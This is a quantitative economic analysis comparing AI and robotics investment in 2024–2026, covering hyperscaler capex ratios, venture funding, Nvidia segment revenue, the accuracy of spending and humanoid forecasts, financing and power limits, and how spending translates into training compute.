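The ratios of AI to robotics investment are lower when both figures cover the same year and the robotics figure includes integration costs. The 2025 robot value is an estimate at 2024 prices, and robots with integration cost two to three times as much as the robots alone.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Robots alone | Ratio | Robots with integration | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
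| 2024 | $241 billion | $16.7 billion | 14 to 1 | $33–50 billion | 5–7 to 1 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $18.5 billion | 22 to 1 | $37–56 billion | 7–11 to 1 |

The ratios that include integration are fairer, but they still treat all capex as AI spending, although only about half to three-quarters of it is. They also depend on which companies' capex is counted and on whether the robots added in 2025 were cheaper than earlier ones.

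To see how much these uncertainties matter together, we can give each input a low and a high value for 2025.

| Input | For the lowest ratio | For the highest ratio | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capex | $359 billion (four companies) | $465 billion (nine companies) | × 1.3 |
| AI share of capex | 50% | 75% | × 1.5 |
| Value of robots | $18.5 billion | $16.7 billion | × 1.1 |
| Integration multiple | 3 | 2 | × 1.5 |

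Lowest ratio: (359 × 0.5) ÷ (18.5 × 3) = 3.2

Highest ratio: (465 × 0.75) ÷ (16.7 × 2) = 10.4

Companies spent between 3 and 10 times as much on AI equipment as on installed industrial robots. Either extreme is unlikely, because all four inputs would have to be wrong in ways that push the ratio in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them in the usual way (adding the squares of their logarithms) gives a narrower range of about 4 to 8, with a middle value near 6.

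Within these ranges, the AI share and the integration multiple have equal effects on the ratio of AI to robotics investment. But integration matters most overall, because leaving it out doubles or triples the ratio.

The ratio leaves out AI equipment bought by smaller cloud companies, which would raise it, and service robots, which would lower it. Adding the nearly $15 billion of revenue at the three largest service-robot makers lowers the ratio's middle value from about 6 to just over 4, although some of that revenue is for servicing or comes from households.

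### Venture funding

Crunchbase is the only tracker with usable 2025 figures for both AI and robotics. It recorded a little over $200 billion in funding for AI companies, and its robotics total was probably $13 billion to $15 billion. AI companies therefore raised 13 to 15 times as much as robotics companies.

Some companies, such as developers of robot foundation models, may be in both totals. Even if every robotics company were also in the AI total, removing them all from that total would lower the ratio by only one, for example from 14 to 13.

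Combining figures from different trackers produces a much wider range. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that AI companies raised $265 billion in 2025, but she didn't name the tracker. Dividing that by the lowest robotics estimate, $13 billion, gives 20 to 1. Dividing Crunchbase's $200 billion for AI by CB Insights' $40.7 billion for robotics gives 5 to 1. Most of the uncertainty comes from robotics, where the highest estimate is about three times the lowest, compared with 1.3 times for AI.

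Kress also said that AI companies spend roughly 70% of their venture funding on computing. If that is right, the $200 billion Crunchbase counted left about $60 billion for wages and everything else, around four times what robotics companies raised. The real multiple is somewhat higher because robotics companies buy computing too. Still, computing seems to account for much of the funding gap, and the gap in money for engineers is smaller.

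Companies developing self-driving cars raised about $1 billion in the Americas, Europe and Israel in 2025. Counting that money as robotics investment instead of AI investment would lower the ratio of AI to robotics investment only slightly, from about 14 to 13.

The same change has a large effect in 2026. Kress said that AI companies raised more than $400 billion in the first half of the year, while Crunchbase counted $18.8 billion for robotics, a ratio of about 21 to 1. The ratio using only Crunchbase's data is probably lower, because Kress's AI figure for 2025 was about a third higher than Crunchbase's. If the same was true in 2026, the ratio was about 16 to 1.

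Counting Waymo's $16 billion round as robotics investment instead of AI investment cuts both estimates of the ratio roughly in half. If the AI total included the round, the higher estimate falls from about 21 to 11, since (400 − 16) ÷ (18.8 + 16) ≈ 11, and the lower estimate falls from 16 to 8.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia sells chips to both industries, so its accounts avoid some of the problems with comparing trackers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. The rest of the company brought in about $8.2 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

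The ratio of 13 to 1 is a minimum, because most of the $8.2 billion is unrelated to robots. That figure covers Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations and equipment for mobile networks as well as robotics and cars (Nvidia, 2026).

In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $62.3 billion in data centre revenue and $604 million in automotive revenue, a ratio of 103 to 1. For the full financial year, the figures were $193.7 billion and $2.3 billion, or 84 to 1. Nvidia stopped publishing automotive revenue separately in the next quarter, which ended in April 2026, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026).

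If automotive revenue had grown since January at the same rate as Edge Computing, it would have been about $850 million in the latest quarter, and the ratio would be 126 to 1. If it hadn't grown at all, the ratio would be 178 to 1. Including revenue from robot computers would lower both ratios, but Nvidia doesn't publish that figure.

Nvidia also uses a broader category, "physical AI", to which it attributed $6 billion of revenue in the financial year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag. Using that figure lowers the ratio from 84:1 to 32:1. By May, physical AI revenue was more than $9 billion over twelve months, including sales for robotaxis, according to MarketBeat's *Nvidia Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same period was about $230 billion, so the ratio was at most 26:1.

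Much of that physical AI revenue probably comes from data centres. Kress said that carmakers spent $8 billion on equipment for their own sites in the twelve months to July 2026, and she discussed this as part of data-centre sales. Carmakers use such equipment for tasks such as training driving software. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the same period was about $278 billion. If automotive revenue stayed near $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year, data-centre revenue was 116 times as large. Counting the carmakers' $8 billion as automotive revenue instead lowers the ratio to (278 − 8) ÷ (2.4 + 8), or 26 to 1.

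Either ratio is defensible, because a chip in a car and a chip that trains the car's software both contribute to the same product. The higher ratio groups chips by where they are installed, while the lower ratio comes closer to grouping them by what customers use them for.

### Is the gap widening?

The dollar gap between AI and robotics has widened on all three measures. The ratio of AI to robotics has also risen for equipment and for Nvidia's sales, but probably not for venture funding.

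| Comparison | Period | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperscaler capex and robots without integration | 2024 | 14 to 1 | $224 billion |
| | 2025 | 22 to 1 | $398 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue and all its other revenue | Quarter to October 2025 | 9 to 1 | $45 billion |
| | Quarter to October 2026 | 13 to 1 | $99 billion |

Capex rose 73% in 2025, while the estimated value of robot installations rose about 11%. Including integration costs doesn't change the robot growth rate as long as the same multiple is used for both years. AI's share of capex probably rose in 2025, in which case the gap between spending on AI equipment and spending on robots grew even faster than the table shows.

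Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026, while its Edge Computing revenue grew 42%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Physical AI revenue may be growing faster than data-centre revenue. Between the two dates for which Nvidia reported it, twelve-month physical AI revenue rose by about half, while data-centre revenue rose by less than a fifth. But Nvidia may have changed what it counts, and both physical AI figures are rounded.

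Venture funding has grown very quickly in both AI and robotics. By Kress's figures, AI companies raised money in the first half of 2026 at about three times the pace of 2025. Crunchbase's robotics total grew to between 2.5 and 2.9 times its earlier pace. Without OpenAI's round of roughly $120 billion, AI funding ran at about 2.1 times the pace of 2025, which is slower growth than in robotics.

### Robots need more money per customer

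AI and robotics need capital for different things. Millions of people can share a data centre once it is built, but a robot serves one place at a time, so each additional customer needs another machine. A large ratio of AI to robotics investment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that robotics is underfunded.

Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, argue that robotics companies will have to spend most of their capital on robots and factories even if they become as well funded as the hyperscalers. They also tested how many robots can share a data-centre chip, by running DreamZero on one Nvidia B300. DreamZero is an Nvidia model that predicts video of what will happen next and works out a robot's movements from it. Each calculation gave a robot instructions for its next 1.6 seconds. With seven robots sharing the chip, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, and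 none of the robots would have had to stop and wait. The researchers used shortcuts to speed up the model but didn't check whether these made the robots worse at their tasks.

A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the campus can power 100,000 chips. At seven robots per chip, they could control 700,000 robots. Those robots would cost $17 billion at $24,000 each, the average price of a humanoid in 2025, or $76 billion at the $109,000 that UBTECH's customers paid. The robots would therefore account for roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the combined cost, even with a model that needs an unusual amount of computing.

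No single campus could control that many robots, because Chiam and colleagues assumed that the chips were close enough to the robots for a signal to make the round trip in 10 milliseconds. Most industrial robots also don't need such a model, since they repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. But the calculation suggests that the ratio would fall sharply, and could reverse, if general-purpose robots became common. A billion humanoids at $24,000 each would cost $24 trillion, almost 58 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

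AI spending also pays for some of the software that robots use. Nvidia develops robot foundation models and simulation tools and publishes several of them openly, and its robotics customers include Boston Dynamics and NEURA Robotics. Kress said that Amazon will use Nvidia's robotics software and chips in its warehouse robots. A start-up that adapts a free model doesn't have to raise the money to train one. The training cost is part of Nvidia's research budget, so it isn't counted in robotics totals.

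### Is robotics underfunded?

Robotics is underfunded if the next dollar invested in it would produce more benefit than the next dollar invested in AI. The ratio of total AI investment to total robotics investment doesn't show whether this is the case. Governments spend far more on roads than on lighthouses, for example, but that doesn't mean lighthouses are underfunded.

The argument that investors neglect robotics is older than the current boom. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a forum for robot developers that probably dates from 2023, quotes an article that makes this argument. According to the article, fewer people work on robotics than on AI, investors expect poor returns because earlier robotics companies produced them, and companies that build robots tend to keep what they learn to themselves. If so, low expectations could persist because companies without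 money can't build the robots that would change investors' minds. One participant in the discussion added that a robot able to do any physical job would raise productivity more than the next large language model.

South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about seven times the world average of 152, according to IFR (2026). This gap is some evidence that factories elsewhere may be missing profitable uses for machines that already work. However, South Korea makes many cars and electronics, which are well suited to robots, so other countries wouldn't necessarily benefit from buying as many.

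The AI boom may also make robots harder to build. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's gross margin is in the mid-to-high 70s percent on data-centre chips but only in the mid-60s on Jetson, its line of computers for robots. Nvidia therefore has a reason to use its limited manufacturing capacity for data centres. So far this is a minor problem, because a million robot chips in 2030 would need only about 10,000 wafers. Memory is a more serious constraint, because the newest Jetson needs 128 gigabytes and AI data centres are absorbing most of the growth in supply.

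Robotics may not be underfunded, because AI companies have customers now and makers of general-purpose robots mostly don't. Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia's customers wanted enough chips to double its growth in the next financial year, but that limited supply would hold revenue growth to about 70%. Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, but its sales since then support the claim. Chiam and colleagues expect that robot makers won't need chips in large numbers for years. Factories and warehouses took only about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

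Hardware also makes experiments expensive. One participant in the forum discussion compared the price of a useful two-legged robot, $100,000 or more, with that of a $2,000 laptop, which a programmer can also use for other work. Humanoids have since become cheaper, but they still break, need space and can only practise in real time. Robotics research may therefore produce results more slowly per dollar, which is a reason for investors to spend less on it, though it could also justify more government funding.

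Relative to current sales, investors put more money into robotics than into AI. In 2025, general-purpose robotics companies raised about 14 times what was spent on humanoids that year. AI companies raised five to seven times the $39 billion that customers spent on AI models and development platforms. Investors pay for future sales, so the higher multiple doesn't prove that robotics has enough money, but it strongly suggests that investors aren't ignoring it. Funding also varies by country. Robotics funding in China has overtaken that in the United States, according to Liao (2026), in *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom*.

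Robotics probably gets less investment than AI more because robots aren't ready for wider use than because investors neglect them. If companies bought far more humanoids today, most of the machines would have too little useful work to do. Underfunding is more plausible in shared research, such as collecting data on how robots handle objects. Every developer could use that data, but a company that pays for it has little reason to give it to competitors.

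## How far apart are the forecasts, and how accurate have earlier ones been?

Forecasters have underestimated AI spending three years in a row, and their forecasts for 2027 range from about $1.1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. Robot forecasts differ moderately for ordinary factory machines and enormously for humanoids.

### Seven forecasts of the same year

TrendForce has the clearest record to check, because it has repeatedly forecast the combined 2026 capex of the largest cloud companies. It forecast growth of 24% in October 2025 (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025), 40% in November (*CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026*, 2025) and 61% in February 2026 (*Top Eight CSPs’ CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026*, 2026).

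Those three forecasts covered eight companies. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) added ByteDance as the ninth. To compare the forecasts on the same base, the last column applies every growth rate to the roughly $465 billion that all nine companies spent in 2025.

| Date of forecast | Growth in 2026 | Capex of nine companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 24% | about $580 billion |
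| November 2025 | 40% | about $650 billion |
| February 2026 | 61% | about $750 billion |
| May 2026 | 79% | about $830 billion |
| 3 August 2026 | 90% | about $890 billion |
| 25 August 2026 | 98% | about $920 billion |
| October 2026 | 106% | $957 billion |

If the latest forecast is right, the first was about $380 billion too low. Even the February forecast, which came out after most of the companies had given guidance for the year, was about $210 billion too low.

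The companies' own guidance moved less. Fitzgerald gives it at three dates.

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Date of guidance | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2026 | 175–185 | 200 | over 140 | 115–135 | over 640 |
| July 2026 | 195–205 | 220 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
| October 2026 | 195–205 | 220 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate. Excluding Microsoft, the midpoint rose 11%, from $505 billion to $560 billion, while TrendForce's forecast rose 28% between February and October.

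Alphabet and Meta could still miss their guidance. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its guidance. Meta had spent $86 billion and would need to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion, although it has never spent more than $34.9 billion in a quarter. Late deliveries could push some of this spending into 2027.

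### Analysts' forecasts

The consensus forecast was also too low in both 2024 and 2025. Analysts began each year expecting hyperscalers' capex to grow by roughly 20%, but it grew by more than 50%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

According to Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak*, analysts' consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 was $667 billion in March. They had added $127 billion since the fourth-quarter earnings season, so the earlier forecast must have been about $540 billion. Comparing these figures with Vanguard's spending totals shows how far off each forecast was.

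| Year | Consensus near the start of the year | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | about $185 billion | $241 billion | 1.30 |
| 2025 | about $289 billion | $416 billion | 1.44 |
| 2026 | about $540 billion | $777 billion (latest consensus) | 1.44 |

Forecasters who thought the consensus was too low also predicted less spending than analysts now expect. In December 2025, when the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, Goldman Sachs said that spending might exceed it by as much as $200 billion, which would have brought the total to $727 billion.

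CreditSights also forecast more than the consensus. Its first estimate of 2026 capital spending by five companies, including Oracle, was $602 billion (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*). It raised this to $620 billion in January and $750 billion in February (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*). Even $750 billion is probably too low, because guidance from the four companies other than Oracle adds up to nearly that much.

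In January 2026, Goldman Sachs analyst Ben Snider expected AI spending to beat the consensus and growth in AI capex to start slowing, according to Fortune (2026). Spending has beaten the consensus, but growth in total capex is rising, from 73% in 2025 to 87% in 2026 on Vanguard's figures.

These errors all come from one boom, so they don't prove that forecasts are always too low. Hyperscalers' capex grew 21% in 2022. Anyone who expected the same growth in 2023 would have forecast $193 billion, but the companies spent $154 billion.

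### How much of the error came from prices?

Much of the extra money is paying for more expensive equipment. TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2026 from 28% to nearly 31% in August (TrendForce, *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026), and to 32.2% by October (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Its forecast for growth in capital spending rose much more, from 79% in May to 106% in October.

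Newer servers also contain more chips, so prices don't account for the whole difference. But TrendForce attributes its higher spending forecast for 2027 partly to more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers.

Memory chips have had the largest price increases. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It also forecasts that memory will account for 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

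The 68% share for memory is hard to believe. If total capex grows 50% in 2027, as TrendForce expected at the time, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%, because its share would drop from 53% to 32% (0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48, compared with 0.53 the year before). The nine companies would also spend about $940 billion on memory. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory revenue to pass $1 trillion that year, so unless revenue is well above that, very little memory would be left for phones, PCs and other uses.

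Gartner's forecast of worldwide semiconductor revenue in 2026 also changed quickly, rising from more than $1.3 trillion in April (Gartner, 2026) to $1.6 trillion by August.

### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts for 2027 cover different companies. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), from the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, adds the rocket company SpaceX to the usual five. Two Chinese news reports give the investment banks' forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects $1.2 trillion in global cloud capital spending, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026), and Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in AI capital spending by the largest cloud providers, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

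| Forecaster | Companies | Capex in 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers, not named | about $1.1 trillion | 42% |
| Morgan Stanley | "Global cloud", not listed | $1.2 trillion | 30% |
| Goldman Sachs | Five American companies | $1.2 trillion | over 50% |
| S&P Global Ratings | The same five and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion | not given |
| TrendForce | Five American and four Chinese | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |

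About two-thirds of the gap between Vanguard's total and TrendForce's comes from the number of companies they count, so growth rates are a better measure of how much the forecasters disagree. Growth of 30% from Vanguard's $777 billion for 2026 would give $1.0 trillion, and growth of 60% would give $1.2 trillion.

The consensus forecast for 2027 has also risen, from $920 billion in June (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*) to about $1.1 trillion by late September. Since the start of 2026, analysts have raised their combined forecasts for 2026 and 2027 for five companies by 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion (赵, *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*).

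Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more in 2027 but haven't given amounts. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

### Forecasts to 2030

In Vanguard's chart, the consensus stops growing after 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. This may be because analysts expect the boom to level off, or because few of them publish detailed forecasts that far ahead. S&P's models generally assume a turning point in 2028, when revenue accelerates and capex grows more slowly.

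Lee and Greenbaum's *Tracking Trillions* (2026) starts from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales and adds the cost of the data centres and power that the chips would need. Annual spending in its baseline rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.22 trillion in 2028 and $1.58 trillion in 2030, according to the yearly breakdown from Goldman Sachs, where both work. The baseline covers AI investment by all buyers, so it should differ from forecasts of hyperscalers' capex, but it also keeps growing when the consensus forecast doesn't.

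*The cost of compute*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey in 2025, sets out three scenarios for AI data centres and measures capacity in gigawatts of electrical power.

| Scenario | Capacity added, 2025–2030 | Investment | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

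The cost per gigawatt varies little, so nearly all of the spread comes from how much computing customers will want. The low scenario already looks unlikely. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts worldwide AI investment of about $1 trillion in 2026. If investment stayed at that level from 2026 through 2030, it would total $5 trillion.

Lee and Greenbaum argue that the cost of supplying a given amount of computing is uncertain too. It depends most on how long a chip stays useful. A company with $1 trillion of chips has to spend $250 billion a year replacing them if they last four years, but $167 billion if they last six.

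Forecasts also depend on construction costs. A conventional cloud data centre might have cost $10 million per megawatt, while the next generation of AI data centres increasingly costs $15 million to $20 million. Goldman Sachs expects companies to add about 35 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027 (张, *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*). At that scale, the difference between $15 million and $20 million per megawatt would add up to $175 billion that year.

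Cheaper chips might not reduce spending, because buyers may use more of them. Lee and Greenbaum mostly assume in their baseline that buyers will. They also expect memory prices to return to normal eventually, and so to have little effect on the six-year total. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is compatible with this only if memory prices fall a lot afterwards.

### Can the companies pay for it?

The four largest companies had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's had been negative for the first time between April and June, and its shares fell nearly 7% after it reported those results, according to Fortune (2026).

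S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to be negative at all six companies in its forecast in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. The companies will therefore depend more on borrowing, selling shares and leasing. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought that a shortage of supplies or investor enthusiasm would limit capex before a shortage of cash did, but cash is now a more serious limit than it was then.

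Goldman Sachs later reportedly estimated that the companies could raise at most about $1.4 trillion for 2027. It added the cash that hyperscalers generate to the amount that the market for highly rated corporate bonds could absorb. Its base case at the time was $1.1 trillion, which it reached by comparing AI with railway construction and the growth of the car industry, when the additional investment reached 2% to 3% of GDP.

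Such historical comparisons are a loose guide. Goldman Sachs has put the peaks of earlier technology booms at 1.5% of GDP or more in one report and at 2% to 5% in another. For the American economy, 1.5% is about $450 billion a year and 5% is about $1.5 trillion.

Existing contracts make a sudden cut less likely. Alphabet, for example, would have trouble reducing its spending quickly if demand for AI fell. At the end of September, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate. Not all of that money will become capex, because the commitments also cover energy and parts for computing systems that Alphabet sells to others.

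### Will there be enough electricity?

Gartner (2026) says the availability of power now limits AI capacity. It expects data centres worldwide to need 290 gigawatts by 2030, up from 132 in 2026, while McKinsey's middle scenario implies about 220 gigawatts.

Requests to connect data centres to the grid are a poor guide to future construction. Developers submit several requests for one project to see which site gets power first, and some only want to sell the connection rights, according to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*, which reports on a McKinsey analysis. McKinsey still expects a power shortfall in parts of the United States.

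A power shortage mainly delays spending. In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, projects finish late but companies eventually build about as much as they planned. Long delays could lead companies to cancel projects if investors began to doubt that revenue would arrive in time.

### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Goldman Sachs calculated what six companies would have to earn from 2028 to 2030 on the $1.73 trillion it expects them to spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. According to 张 and 赵, the calculation assumes that chips and servers make up 70% of the spending and last five years, that buildings make up the rest and last 15 years, and that the companies aim for a 15% return after tax.

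| Part of the calculation | Per year |
|---|---:|
| Profit after tax, at 15% of $863 billion | $129.5 billion |
| Profit before tax | $164 billion |
| Depreciation | $276 billion |
| Power, staff and upkeep | about $34 billion |
| Revenue needed | about $474 billion |

The revenue needed over three years comes to $1.42 trillion, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google would need about $1 trillion. Goldman Sachs compares this with customers' existing orders. The three companies had a combined cloud backlog of $1.69 trillion in mid-2026, but a large part of this comes from a few AI laboratories, which can pay only if investors keep funding them.

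The calculation's target is also too low, because it uses one year's average capex, $863 billion, when the companies will have invested twice that. Earning 15% on the full $1.73 trillion would take about $1.9 trillion of revenue over the three years. That target is somewhat too strict, because the equipment loses value during the period, so a fair one lies between the two. If chips last three years instead of five, depreciation adds another $160 billion a year.

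### Forecasts for robots

The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that makers of industrial robots will have revenue of $21 billion in 2030. In the same article, Deloitte cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that humanoid robots will be a $5 trillion industry by 2050. The forecasts cover different machines and are for dates twenty years apart, but people quote both as evidence of where robotics is going.

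Deloitte's forecast depends on factories installing a million robots in 2030, but its method gives only 900,000. It starts from 500,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 and adds 100,000 every year from 2027 to 2030. The starting point was also too low, since factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. If installations kept growing at the 2025 rate of 11% a year, they would reach about a million in 2030.

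The revenue figure has a similar problem. Deloitte describes $21 billion as almost twice the 2024 level, implying revenue of about $11 billion that year. But IFR's latest estimate of the value of a year's installations is $16.7 billion, and $21 billion is only about a quarter more than that.

An older prediction by Deloitte was more accurate. In its forecasts for 2020, Deloitte expected sales of industrial robots to grow slowly, and it reports that they stayed at around 500,000 a year from 2021. The prediction held until 2024, though a forecast of slow growth is easier to get right than a specific figure.

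Deloitte forecast that 15,000 humanoids would be sold for industrial work in 2026, for revenue of $210 million to $270 million. That looks too high, because factories and logistics companies took only about 4,000 in the first half of the year. Yet makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids of all kinds in nine months, so 15,000 would have been far too low as a forecast of total shipments.

Short-range forecasts of robotics funding have had mixed results. F-Prime's 2025 projection, made with about four months of the year left, was 5% below its revised total. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find enough customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*.

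One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total, at 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. Without that round, the 2025 total would still have been well above the total for all of 2024.

State of AI explains that it had not separated the question of whether humanoids would succeed commercially from whether investors would keep funding the attempt. It still says its doubts about customers may prove right. But investors didn't wait for sales, because they were betting that AI models would eventually make humanoids useful for many tasks.

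### Small differences in growth become large

Long-range forecasts diverge because growth compounds. Suppose a market is worth $100 billion today.

| Annual growth | After one year | After five years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | $120 billion | $249 billion |
| 40% | $140 billion | $538 billion |

After one year the higher forecast is 17% above the lower one, and after five years it is more than twice as large.

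Forecasts of humanoid robot sales in 2050 are an extreme case. Sales were about $440 million in 2025 and would have to grow 45% a year for 25 years to reach $5 trillion. At 35% a year, they would reach about $800 billion. Nobody can estimate a 25-year growth rate to within ten percentage points for a product that few factories use yet.

### What forecasters gain

Most of these forecasters benefit when people expect a large market. Investment banks arrange the borrowing and share sales that pay for data centres, consulting firms advise the companies that build them, and research firms sell reports about them. This might explain some of the enthusiasm for humanoids, especially as forecasters are unlikely to face consequences if their predictions for 2050 turn out to be wrong.

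A likely reason AI forecasts have been too low is that analysts stay close to company guidance and to each other, since being wrong alone is worse for a career than being wrong with everyone else. 张 reports that Goldman Sachs describes its above-consensus forecast for 2027 as closer to what investors really expect, which suggests that the published consensus lags behind investors' views. Companies also have a reason to give cautious guidance, because investors may punish them for spending too much.

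### Building a range from past errors

Past errors are a better guide to uncertainty than the gap between current forecasts, because forecasters who rely on the same guidance can all be wrong together. In the last three years, spending was 1.30 to 1.44 times the consensus forecast. Multiplying the 2027 consensus of $1.1 trillion by those ratios gives $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

The low end of the range has to come from outside the boom years. In 2023, hyperscalers' capex was 0.8 times what the previous year's growth implied. The same shortfall in 2027 would put it at about $0.9 trillion, so a cautious range is $0.9 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

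The most likely part of that range is probably $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Analysts expect growth of 42% in 2027, whereas at the start of each of the last three years they expected 20% to 30%, so they have already corrected some of their earlier caution. Spending above $1.4 trillion would also exceed Goldman Sachs's estimate of what the companies can finance.

The range for 2030 is too wide to be much use. If the consensus growth multiplier is off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction every year for four years, the result roughly doubles or halves, so a forecast of $1.2 trillion becomes anything from $0.6 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

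Industrial robots are easier to forecast. At an average price of $25,000, installations in 2030 will be worth about $15 billion if they stay at 600,000 a year, and $25 billion if they reach a million. Prices will average roughly that much in 2030 if they keep falling from IFR's 2024 average at the rate Deloitte assumes. For humanoids, there is no long record of forecast errors to use, and even forecasts for the current year are unstable. UBTECH, for example, has roughly doubled its own shipment target for 2026.

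## Does more investment in AI lead to more capable AI?

More investment leads to more capable AI, but with a delay, and each equal step in capability takes more computing than the last. Even an accurate forecast of spending therefore isn't enough to predict what AI systems will be able to do. Better methods have probably contributed at least as much as extra computing in recent years. But investment also pays for the experiments that produce those methods, so it matters more than comparing the two suggests.

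### From a dollar to a more capable model

Companies buy chips, which add to the world's stock of AI computing. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own or rent part of that stock, and divide it between training models, running experiments and serving customers. Algorithmic progress then lets them get a more capable model from the same number of operations. The chain can be written as a product:

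effective training compute = working chips × computing per chip × developer's share of the chips × share used for training × algorithmic efficiency

"Effective" compute is adjusted for how efficiently the methods use it. A developer that finds a way to reach the same result with half the operations doubles its effective compute without buying anything. The factors multiply, so doubling the number of chips leaves effective training compute unchanged if the share used for training halves at the same time.

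Epoch AI has estimated growth in the computing power of new chips, the world's stock of chips and OpenAI. It also tracks the training compute of leading language models. The table shows these alongside the hyperscalers' capex. The delays in the table are approximate.

| Step | Growth in a year | Delay before the next step |
|---|---:|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex | 1.7-fold in 2025 | Months for chips, years for a new site |
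| Computing power of new chips | 2.7-fold in 2025 | Weeks or months to install and test |
| World stock of AI computing | 3-fold in 2025 | Little, once a developer has a contract |
| OpenAI's computing | about 4-fold in 2024 and 2025 | Months of experiments |
| Training compute of leading language models | about 5-fold since 2020 | About three months for a training run |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6-fold, very uncertain | Months from an idea to a released model |

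Computing grew faster than spending partly because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Capex rose 1.7-fold in 2025 and the computing power of new chips rose 2.7-fold, so each dollar of capex bought about 1.6 times as much AI computing as in 2024. Some of that increase came from hyperscalers shifting their budgets towards AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power of those shipments doubled.

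OpenAI's computing grew faster than the world's stock of chips because the company took a larger share of it. Developers can also increase training compute by putting more of their computing into a single run or by training for longer. All three increases have limits, so in the long run training compute can't grow faster than the stock of chips.

Spending on chips can affect a released model within about a year, but spending on buildings takes longer. Meta's leased sites in Louisiana and Texas, for example, can't improve a 2026 model, because the leases begin in 2028 at the earliest.

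### The stock of chips and one year's spending

A developer can train on all its working chips, including those from earlier years, so annual spending matters mainly for what it adds to the total.

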